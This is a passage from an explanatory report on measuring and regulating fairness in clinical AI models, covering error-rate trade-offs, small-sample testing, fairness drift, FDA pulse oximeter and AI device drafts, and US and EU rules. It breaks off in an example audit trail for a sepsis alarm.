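The difference in PPV follows from the disease rates. In a group of N patients with disease rate p, the model gives N × p × (1 − FNR) correct alarms, where FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of cases it misses. It gives N × (1 − p) × FPR false alarms, where FPR is the false-positive rate. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to correct alarms is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

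(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute about criminal justice:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different disease rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never gives a false alarm. Lowering the older patients' PPV to 50% while keeping 90% sensitivity would raise their false-positive rate to 39%. The model would then achieve predictive parity by giving false sepsis alarms for 200 more older patients.

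The dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants.

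Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They showed that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal disease rates or the model predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within each group, an average score for ill patients that is the same in both groups, and an average score for healthy patients that is also the same in both.

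The theorem follows from calibration, which makes the predicted risks in a group add up to its number of cases. If a share p of the group is ill, and ill patients score x on average and healthy ones y, then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If ill patients average 60% in both groups, healthy patients must average about 4% in the younger group and 17% in the older one. When disease rates differ, the healthy averages can match only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Even a model that only nearly meets all three fairness conditions needs nearly equal disease rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem also applies to doctors who estimate risks without software.

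Some fairness measures can still be satisfied together when disease rates differ. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold if false-positive rates differ, as in the 39% example. A hospital can also keep calibrated risks and equalise the error rates of its alarms by using a different threshold for each group, but then two patients with the same predicted risk may get different treatment. Demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the alarm sounds as often for healthy patients as for ill ones, which makes it useless. Because no alarm can satisfy every measure, a legal duty to test for bias has to specify which one applies.

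### Choosing a measure for a clinical decision

Unequal error rates do not prove that a model serves one group badly. Suppose every patient's true risk of sepsis is either 5% or 50%, and the model always estimates it correctly. Of 1,000 younger patients, 100 are at the higher risk, and of 1,000 older patients, 500 are. If the alarm sounds for any patient whose estimated risk is above 20%, it catches 50 of 95 cases among younger patients (53%) and 250 of 275 among older patients (91%). To equalise these percentages, the hospital would have to sound the alarm for low-risk younger patients or ignore high-risk older ones.

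Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model for each group generally does not have equal error rates across groups. They advise evaluators to state why they think the groups differ and to compare patients with similar characteristics. The best model for each group is always calibrated within groups, so calibration is a more natural requirement than equal error rates, but it is too weak to use alone. A model that gave every younger patient the group's average risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but with an alarm threshold of 20% it would miss all their cases.

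The most important fairness measure depends on what happens after the prediction. A missed sepsis case delays antibiotics, and Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite evidence that each hour's delay in septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They would compare the share of missed cases between groups at a fixed alarm rate. Fixing the rate is sensible because a model can miss fewer cases if it raises more alarms. They also prioritise the share of missed cases for models used to decide who gets extra support after leaving hospital, where a false positive mainly wastes resources.

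For a model that sends patients for a biopsy, false positives matter more, so a hospital should look at the false-positive rate and positive predictive value. When doctors use a predicted risk of death to discuss treatment goals with a family, the predicted risk has to be accurate, so calibration within groups is the main concern.

### Small groups

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of diseased patients, not on the size of the whole group. For a sensitivity s measured on n diseased patients, the usual 95% margin is:

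1.96 × √(s × (1 − s)/n)

A sensitivity of 90% measured on 40 diseased patients is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Increasing the sample tenfold, to 400 diseased patients, cuts the margin only to about 3 points. The formula behind these margins is rough for small samples.

Even large validation studies give imprecise estimates of performance for small groups. In the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues had 1,129 encounters with Asian patients at Michigan, but only 32 involved sepsis. With 32 cases, a sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of 17 percentage points. For their fairness audit, the researchers compared AUROCs instead of sensitivities and found that performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate.

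With so few cases, a large gap may fail to reach statistical significance, and developers often report this as evidence of fairness. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, propose an equivalence test instead. The developer states in advance the largest acceptable difference between groups, and concludes that the model is fair only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. They calculated how many patients the test would need if sensitivity were truly 75% in both groups and the acceptable ratio of the two sensitivities ran from 0.80 to 1.25.

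| Smaller group's share of patients | Disease rate | Total patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 900 |
| 25% | 25% | 1,200 |
| 10% | 25% | 2,600 |
| 25% | 10% | 3,100 |
| 25% | 1% | 30,700 |

The limit of 0.80 comes from a US guideline on employment, and Watson and colleagues warn against copying it. A model that finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another would meet this limit. The result also depends on how the developer expresses the gap. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have a ratio of 0.83, which is within the limit, but the miss rates of 25% and 10% have a ratio of 2.5. If doctors would tolerate at most five more missed cancers per 100, the lower limit should be about 0.95, and showing that a model meets it takes far more patients.

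Data from patients without a confirmed diagnosis can help estimate how well a model performs in each group. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that uses the scores of several models to estimate how likely each of these patients is to have the condition. On intensive-care records, it reduced the error in subgroup estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. The method is risky for fairness testing, though, because if the models all miss the same patients, the estimate could be precise but wrong.

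### Overlapping groups and missing records

A model can perform equally well for each sex and each race but unequally for combinations of the two. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases among White women and Black men but 70% among White men and Black women, with the same number of cases in all four groups. Its sensitivity is then 80% for men, women, Black patients and White patients, and the difference appears only in a comparison of the four combined groups.

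Combining categories quickly produces many small groups. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40. Testing them all raises the problem of repeated tests again. If a model is fair, 40 independent comparisons, each with a 5% error rate, have an 87% chance of producing at least one false finding of bias. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the remaining patients and applies a Bonferroni correction. Some of its groups were found by software in the data. These need checking on new patients, because a search for poor results will find some that are due to chance.

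Many hospitals and datasets lack the records these comparisons need. Race was unknown for 2% to 8% of encounters in the study of Epic's second model. Evaluators may drop patients whose race is unknown, but these patients can differ from the rest. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* examines a points score for organ failure in 64,015 intensive-care patients. Patients with missing demographic information died more often than others, and the score's predictions were particularly poorly calibrated for them. Evaluators should therefore report "unknown" as a separate group. A high death rate in that group may mean that staff had no time to ask very sick patients about their background.

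### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every definition above treats the recorded outcome as the truth. The best-known case of biased medical software came from a poor choice of outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. They had data on 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites industry estimates that health systems applied such programs to about 200 million Americans a year.

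The program predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and used them as a stand-in for need. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so the program predicted lower costs for them. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients with very high risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

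A fairness test that used costs as the outcome could have missed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the program predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A sepsis model could have the same fault if doctors tested one group less often, leaving more of that group's cases unlabelled. Before comparing error rates, evaluators need to check whether ill patients in each group are equally likely to have their illness recorded.

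Input measurements can also be biased. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, failed to show dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

### Recent studies of medical models

Models newer than the program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined also perform unequally between groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. On 666 images it was about as accurate overall as three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did. On a much larger set from Boston, it wrongly rated sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and more often still if they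 were Black women. This error rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

Differences in disease between age groups may explain part of that gap, in line with Pfohl and colleagues' argument. But the radiologists had smaller gaps than the model on the same 666 images, so disease rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the paper's figures look too precise. It reports a gap of 24.1 points between the sexes for multiple nodules, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0, although only 102 images showed that finding. If those images were split evenly between men and women, the gap would be uncertain by at least 12 points either way.

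Yang and colleagues could also predict a patient's race from CheXzero's internal data with an AUROC of 0.78, whereas radiologists did little better than guessing. A developer therefore can't make a model fair just by withholding patients' race from it.

*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients when predicting cancer over 12 months. The paper suggests that the model learned less about groups with fewer patients in the database. That may be true for race, but women were also in the minority and their AUROC was slightly higher than men's.

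Whether a model is found to be biased can also depend on the measure. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025) compares nine chest X-ray models using data from 814 patients. The second-best model showed bias in its agreement with radiologists' severity scores, but none on two measures based on error rates.

Generative models need a different kind of test. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that some AI models recommended more care, particularly mental health evaluations, because of a patient's background rather than medical need. An evaluator can check for this by changing only the patient's stated background in a case and comparing the model's answers.

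### Fairness drift

A model that was fair at approval may not stay fair. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups. It can happen without any update, for example if a new treatment changes the course of a disease mainly in older patients. An update can also cause it, because retraining a model to reduce its average error gives most weight to the largest group.

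In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed three models for ten years in US hospitals for military veterans. They had records of 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients. They trained the models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with White patients.

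One copy of each model stayed locked. Software monitored the other copy's calibration across all patients and adjusted that copy's predicted risks when calibration worsened. It made two adjustments to the mortality model, four to the pneumonia model and six to the readmission model.

| Model | Accuracy gap between women and men when locked | Effect of updates on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Returned it to near its original size |
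| Mortality | Widened | Slowed its growth |
| Pneumonia | Widened | No clear effect |

The locked pneumonia model's accuracy also fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell more for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the resulting gap.

The pneumonia model gave the opposite impression when judged by calibration. In the locked version, calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed and the model looked fairer. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap than in the locked version. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have counted worse calibration for men as progress, so hospitals should also track performance within each group.

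The measures gave conflicting results from the start. In 2013, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women (interval 1 to 34 points). Women had pneumonia less often, and using the same threshold for both groups tends to produce this pattern when disease rates differ.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and only 9% of the operations were on women. The updates adjusted the scale of the predicted risks without retraining the underlying trees, so full retraining could have larger effects on fairness in either direction.

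A hospital could run a CUSUM chart for each group to catch such changes, but it would need to set the alarm limits locally. In Roy and colleagues' simulations of fairness monitoring, false alarms depended much more on the particular set of patients than on the disease. Small groups also take longer to monitor. A group that accounts for one in ten sepsis cases takes ten times as long as the whole hospital to fill a batch of 20 cases.

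### Whether equality lowers accuracy

The main objection to enforcing equal error rates is that it can harm some patients without helping others. Suppose a model catches 90% of sepsis cases in men and 80% in women. Software could equalise the two rates by discarding one in nine of the men's alarms at random. Ten more men in every 100 with sepsis would get no warning, and no woman would benefit.

The review *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments on several clinical datasets in which penalising differences between groups during training made the models worse in nearly every respect.

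Hardt and colleagues argued that equalised odds gives the decision-maker a reason to improve predictions for the disadvantaged group. The argument holds for a bank, which loses money when it can no longer use its most accurate predictions. In a hospital, patients bear much of the harm from a less accurate alarm, so the manufacturer may have less reason to improve it.

Developers can also narrow a gap by improving results for the worse-served group. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that a training method called FAIR-Path reduced performance gaps in pathology models by up to 88.5%. That figure alone does not show whether results improved for some patients or worsened for others. Such reductions may not carry over to new hospitals. According to Lab Manager's *AI medical image analyses can be biased*, retraining image models for fairness worked best when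 the test patients resembled those in the training data.

A developer can leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the gap in error rates between groups in all 48 test runs. Recalibrating the risks separately for each group gave better calibration but reduced the gap in only 19 runs, so which method to choose again depends on the clinical decision.

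The objection that fairness sacrifices accuracy is weakest where the recorded outcome is biased. Predicting illness instead of cost may correct the program's target. The program may then predict cost less accurately, but no patient is worse off for that reason.

THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* recommends asking how much good a model does in each group. Net benefit counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones, weighted by the threshold t at which doctors would act:

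Net benefit = correct alarms/N − false alarms/N × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, the weight is 0.2/0.8, so four false alarms cancel one correct alarm. The update that caught 84% of cases in White patients and 60% in Black patients lost 20 correct alarms among Black patients. That group would be worse off unless the update also removed at least 80 false alarms among them. A manufacturer could refuse to release any update that lowers net benefit in a group. This rule would allow one group to gain more than another, which some people would consider unfair. But it would not require anyone to withhold a correct warning just to make the figures match.

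## Fairness tests that regulators have proposed

The FDA has proposed a numerical fairness test for one kind of device, the pulse oximeter, and the test is still a draft. The main American and European rules for medical AI call for manufacturers to check for differences between groups of patients, and sometimes to disclose them, but set no limit on the size of those differences.

### The pulse oximeter draft

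A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or an ear to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and some oximeters read too high in people with dark skin. A patient whose true saturation is 87% may then get a reassuring reading of 90%. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, issued on 7 January 2025, proposes limits on how far readings may differ between skin tones.

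The manufacturer would measure skin tone in two ways. An assessor compares the participant's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades from light to dark. An instrument also measures the colour of the skin, from which the manufacturer calculates the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Light skin with L* = 70 and b* = 20 has an ITA of 45°, and dark skin with L* = 30 and b* = 14 has an ITA of −55°, a difference of 100°.

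In the laboratory, healthy adults have their oxygen level lowered in steps while staff compare the oximeter's readings with arterial blood samples. The device's bias is its average reading minus the average true value. The draft has three criteria:

| Criterion | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in bias between Monk groups 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |
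| Difference in bias for a 100-degree change in ITA at the sensor | Under 3.5 points | Under 1.5 points |
| Typical error across all participants (root mean square) | Under 3% over the whole range | Under 3% over the whole range |

The manufacturer must show each result with statistical significance, so the whole 95% confidence interval must lie within the limit. Watson and colleagues proposed a similar equivalence test for AI models.

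The FDA recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 paired readings, with at least a quarter of the participants in each Monk group. At least half of the darkest group should have a forehead ITA of −50° or below, which prevents a company from filling that group with people at its lighter end. Men and women should each make up at least 40% of every group. The analysis includes everyone who enrolled, even if some of their readings are missing.

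### One oximeter put through the test

Suppose a company tests a fingertip oximeter on 150 people and gets these results:

| True saturation | Bias, Monk 1–4 | Bias, Monk 5–7 | Bias, Monk 8–10 | Largest gap (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–85% | +0.4 | +1.1 | +2.6 | 2.2 (1.6 to 2.8) | 3.5 | Pass |
| Above 85% | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.3 | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.7) | 1.5 | Fail |

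The typical error is 2.1%, with an upper limit of 2.4%, so the device passes on overall accuracy. Even if it also passes on ITA, it fails because the true gap between the lightest and darkest groups could be as large as 1.7 points in the upper range.

The company could improve the device or plan a larger study. The larger study would need about 2.25 times as many people, or roughly 340, to cut the margin of error from 0.6 to below 0.4 points. The company should not keep adding participants until the result passes, because each extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. For companies unsure of the variability, the FDA suggests an adaptive study, whose design includes rules for enlarging the sample.

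### Why the FDA chose these limits

The existing guidance dates from March 2013. MedTech Dive reports that it called for at least ten participants, at least two of them with dark skin. Two people are too few to give a useful estimate of a difference between groups, and a device can have acceptable overall accuracy despite a large difference. If an oximeter is right on average for eight people and reads 3 points too high for the two with dark skin, with ordinary scatter of 2 points, its typical error is only 2.4%. Even if a quarter of participants had dark skin, the typical error would be 2.5%, still within the 3% limit. A separate limit on the difference between groups is therefore necessary.

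An FDA advisory panel concluded in November 2022 that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this put them at risk. The panel asked for a standard way to assess pigmentation. The agency published a discussion paper a year later, and a second panel broadly agreed with its approach in February 2024.

The draft's tests use skin tone rather than race because pigment interferes with the light, and people of one race vary widely in pigment. Under the draft, the Monk scale is not a proxy for race or ethnicity, and companies should record those separately. The limit is probably looser at low saturations because studies have found the largest differences there. Small errors also matter more near 90%, where a point or two can determine whether a patient gets oxygen.

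A laboratory can bring people in every group to the same true oxygen saturation. This avoids a problem with sepsis models, whose error rates can differ between groups simply because the groups' risks differ. If two people both have a saturation of 87% and the oximeter reads higher for one of them, the difference comes from the measurement.

Even so, a device that passes could miss low oxygen more often in one group. Suppose a device's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that on average it is accurate in light skin but reads 1 point too high in dark skin. Among patients with a true saturation of 87%, it would show 90% or more for about 7% of those with light skin and 16% of those with dark skin. The device could still pass in a large enough study, because the 1-point gap is within the draft's limit. The draft limits the average difference in readings but not the difference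 in the share of missed cases, which equal opportunity compares.

Healthy volunteers also differ from hospital patients. Their circulation is usually good, and the 2022 panel cited poor circulation as another cause of unequal readings. The FDA has funded studies of hospital patients in San Francisco and of children at Stanford, which should show how well the laboratory results apply to these groups.

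### What passing would mean

A company that passed could state on the package that its oximeter performs comparably across a wide variety of skin tones, and the FDA intends to list such devices on its website. The draft recommends that companies collect the same data for oximeters already on sale, but it does not cover sports or wellness products, which the FDA does not review.

The FDA says a significant change to the algorithm that calculates oxygen saturation is likely to require a new 510(k), and it mentions predetermined change control plans as a possible alternative. A plan could let a company retrain the algorithm if each new version passed the skin-tone test, although repeating a 150-person study for every update would discourage frequent updates.

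None of this is yet in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising the oximeter guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the FDA will publish it if resources permit. The 2013 recommendations stand until then. The final version would not bind companies either, because it would still be guidance.

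### The draft on AI-enabled devices

On the same day in January 2025, the FDA issued a much broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which describes what a marketing submission for any AI-enabled device should contain. One of its aims is to obtain evidence on whether a device "benefits all relevant demographic groups" similarly, but it sets no maximum difference between groups.

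Regulators ask the company to plan its subgroup analysis before the study. The analysis should generally cover sex, age, race and ethnicity, as well as disease severity, hospital and make of equipment. The last three matter because a model can mistake patterns linked to them for signs of disease. If all the melanoma photographs in the training data include a ruler, the model may learn to recognise rulers. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients and most of the patients of one race, the model may use signs of race to predict disease.

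The test data should represent the device's intended patients and should generally come from hospitals that did not supply training data. The draft suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A company without demographic data has to explain why the data are missing, why the evidence is still adequate and how it has controlled the risk.

Labelling should give performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals. If users can choose the alarm threshold, the company should give subgroup results at each setting, as applicable. This is useful for the sepsis model because the gap between subgroups in missed cases may be larger or smaller at a threshold of 10% than at 20%.

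A company that claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup needs enough patients in that group for a statistically significant result. Otherwise it only has to make an effort to include "reasonable numbers". A company that makes no claim about Black patients can therefore submit a much less precise result for them than one that claims good performance. This keeps studies affordable, but it gives companies an incentive not to make claims about subgroups.

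The sepsis update described earlier caught 84% of cases in White patients and 60% in Black patients. Under the draft, the manufacturer would report both figures, and the second, based on 100 cases, would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The FDA could ask for more data, require a warning or decide that the device is not safe enough for some of its intended patients. The draft warns that poor results in a subgroup may narrow the population for which a device is suitable. But the device would not automatically fail because of the 24-point gap, and two reviewers could reasonably reach different decisions.

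The FDA has not finalised the draft. Taylor reports that doing so is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which puts it ahead of the oximeter guidance. The agency took comments on its priority list until 30 November 2026.

### Changes in wording on race, ethnicity and sex

The FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, but its language on demographic groups has changed. In the December 2024 text, the FDA asks whether a company's data represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age. It also asks whether the data adequately cover "intersectional groups", such as Black women, and how data management may reduce discriminatory outcomes. In a footnote, it recommends considering further characteristics from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, including disability, religion and veteran status.

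The August 2025 reissue presumably omits that footnote along with the other references to Biden-era policy, but at least some of the substance remains. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), companies are still expected to monitor for changes in performance within subpopulations.

The apparent change from "gender" to "sex" in the December text has parallels in other FDA documents. RAPS (2026) reports that, after a January 2025 executive order, the agency revised a draft on sex differences and published the revision without a formal announcement. The FDA's *Modification of Certain Terminology in Title 21*, a proposed rule of 2026, would replace or delete "gender" throughout the agency's regulations.

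Replacing one word with another need not weaken a test, and may make the data clearer. As the AI draft notes, a hospital and a manufacturer can both have a field called "sex" when one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. Deleting whole groups is more serious, and RAPS's *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance* reports that the 2025 version of a guidance on device studies dropped a section encouraging companies to analyse age, race and ethnicity as well. The AI draft predates these edits and repeatedly calls for data on race and ethnicity, so its final version may call for less.

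### American duties on hospitals and software suppliers

Two other US rules apply to those who use or supply the software. The first, 45 CFR 92.210, implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. Under this rule, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of tools that support clinical decisions. The rule covers any such tool, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. Since 1 May 2025, funding recipients have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

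The duty to search would not have led a hospital to the cost-predicting program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the program did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital has to suspect a problem before it can act on one. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable efforts". A small clinic may do enough by asking the supplier for subgroup results, while a large teaching hospital could be expected to test the tool on its own patients.

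In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the wider 2024 regulation to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The judgment did not remove the duties concerning race, age and disability.

The second rule, HTI-1, covers certified health-record software. The US health department's technology office published it in January 2024. Since January 2025, developers such as Epic that supply a predictive model with their certified software have had to give users access to 31 items of information about the model. These include the intended patients, how the developer tried to make the training data and the model fair, and measures of validity and fairness in testing. Developers must disclose the test results, but no particular result disqualifies a model.

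HTI-1 complements the anti-discrimination rule because a hospital can hardly assess a tool if the supplier keeps its test results secret. In December 2025, the technology office proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove HTI-1's "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation. Comments closed in February 2026. The proposal alone does not change developers' duties, but if the office adopts it as written, hospitals will have to get the information through their contracts, and small hospitals have little bargaining power with a supplier as large as Epic.

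### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and statistically suitable for the groups on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Neither article sets a maximum gap in performance between groups, and neither will apply to most medical devices until August 2028.

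Testing for bias may require data that EU privacy law protects. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can compare its sepsis model's performance between men and women with less legal difficulty than between ethnic groups.

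Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to exceptionally use special-category data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. Developers had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once they had corrected the bias, and record why they needed them.

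The 2026 amendment of the Act began with a Commission proposal in November 2025 to move this permission into a new Article 4a and widen it. The proposal would extend the permission to hospitals that use AI systems and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. This would help hospitals check a model on their own patients instead of relying on the manufacturer's results. The proposal also relaxed "strictly necessary" to "necessary", which European data protection authorities opposed.

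A wider permission would not help where the data were never collected. French hospitals generally do not record patients' ethnicity, so a manufacturer testing a model there would have to ask patients or measure something else, such as skin tone. Skin tone may be the better choice anyway for devices that examine the skin or shine light through it. For a sepsis model, however, it is a poor measure of the unequal access to care that may have distorted the training records.

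### Voluntary recommendations and standards

The most detailed advice on data comes from STANDING Together, a project with more than 350 participants from 58 countries. Its 29 recommendations, published in December 2024, are for people who compile health datasets and people who use them. Compilers should describe who is in the data, who is missing and how they assigned people to groups. Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm, compare the model's performance between them and report any differences. The recommendations do not define an acceptable difference.

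The technical standards also leave that decision to the manufacturer. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The FDA's AI draft recommends a companion document, AAMI CR34971, on applying that standard to machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias in AI and ways to measure it. A manufacturer can follow all three documents and still choose a limit that another manufacturer would reject.

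### How often companies publish subgroup results

When regulators ask for subgroup results without requiring publication, most of those results are not made public. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 17 mentioned performance in demographic subgroups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the validation study.

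*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, found more reporting of results by sex and age, but most summaries still lacked it. Of the 903 devices reviewed, 505 had summaries that described a clinical performance study. Of those 505 summaries, 145 (29%) gave results by sex and 117 (23%) by age. Only about one in six of all 903 devices had published results by sex.

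The three reviews counted different things, so they do not establish a trend. AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, mentions a research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of reporting on participants' diversity in FDA summaries. The reviews also counted only published information, and a company may have given the FDA a full subgroup analysis in confidence. Hospitals cannot see such an analysis, and neither can researchers who want to know whether the agency treats similar gaps the same way.

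The AI draft includes a sample public summary with a model card, a short standard description of the model and its results. Having every company fill in the same card could take little extra work and would make devices much easier to compare.

### Whether regulators should set fixed limits

The history of the oximeter is the best argument for a fixed limit. Researchers reported in 2005 that skin pigment affected readings at low oxygen saturation, and the FDA's 2013 guidance asked companies to include some people with dark skin in their studies. But the problem became a public controversy only during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals used oximeter readings to help decide whom to admit. Because the guidance set no maximum gap in accuracy between skin tones, companies had little reason to reduce it. A limit set in advance also stops companies from finding a reason to call their results acceptable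 after seeing them.

The Star Tribune reports that Minnesota companies said they were already improving their oximeters and making their trials more diverse before the draft appeared. That was after an outcry over a device found in almost every hospital. Publicity can arguably prompt the same changes as regulation, but few AI models will ever attract so much attention.

Sample size is a more serious objection. Suppose the FDA required proof that a sepsis model's sensitivity in a minority group was no more than 5 percentage points below its sensitivity in the majority. If true sensitivity were 80% in both groups, the manufacturer would need about 500 sepsis cases in the smaller group for an 80% chance of passing, even with unlimited data on the larger one. Michigan would need more than five years to collect 500 cases among Asian patients at the rate it recorded them in the study of Epic's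 second model. Pooling cases from several hospitals would help only if they all used the same version of the model.

A limit on error rates could also penalise the best possible model, for the reason Pfohl and colleagues gave. A limit on only the gap between groups encourages levelling down, which means closing the gap by making results worse for the better-served group. An oximeter that read 4 points too high for everyone would have no gap. The FDA's draft prevents this by also limiting the overall error, and any similar test for AI would need the same safeguard.

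These objections make a strong case against a single limit for all medical AI, but a weak one against limits for particular types of device. Software that measures a checkable quantity, such as blood oxygen or heart volume, could have a test much like the one for oximeters. The FDA can already make such a test binding through special controls, which are legal requirements for a whole type of device.

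For predictive models, a more practical rule would limit the harm an update may do to each group. A change control plan already has to state its pass marks in advance. The FDA could ask that these include the largest loss of sensitivity or net benefit that the manufacturer will accept in any group large enough to test. Comparing a new version with the old one on the same patients takes fewer cases than comparing two groups of different people, and differences in disease rates matter much less. The sepsis update that cut sensitivity among Black patients from 80% to 60% would fail this test with only 100 cases. For groups too small to test, the manufacturer would still have to publish the uncertainty and keep collecting data after release.

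## Records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision

Accuracy figures for groups of patients can show that a model misses too many cases, but not why it missed a particular one. When a patient is harmed, a reviewer has to work out what the model did for that patient at that moment. Most hospital and factory software keeps an audit trail, a protected, time-stamped record of who or what created or changed data. To explain a model's output, the reviewer also needs a decision record, which stores the model version, the inputs, the output and anything else needed to reconstruct that output. The reviewer can then replay the decision by running the same version on the same inputs and checking that the result matches the recorded output.

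### What an audit trail leaves out

Suppose a hospital uses version 8 of the sepsis model, with an alarm threshold of 20%. A blood test shows that a 68-year-old man has a lactate of 3.1 mmol/L, high enough to suggest sepsis. The alarm sounds at 04:00. He goes into septic shock and loses most of his kidney function. His family asks why the alarm did not sound at 03:00, when the lactate result was already in his record.

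| Time | Who or what acted | Entry in the audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| 02:50 | Laboratory system | Created lactate result, 3.1 |
| 03:00 | Sepsis software | Created risk score, 17% |
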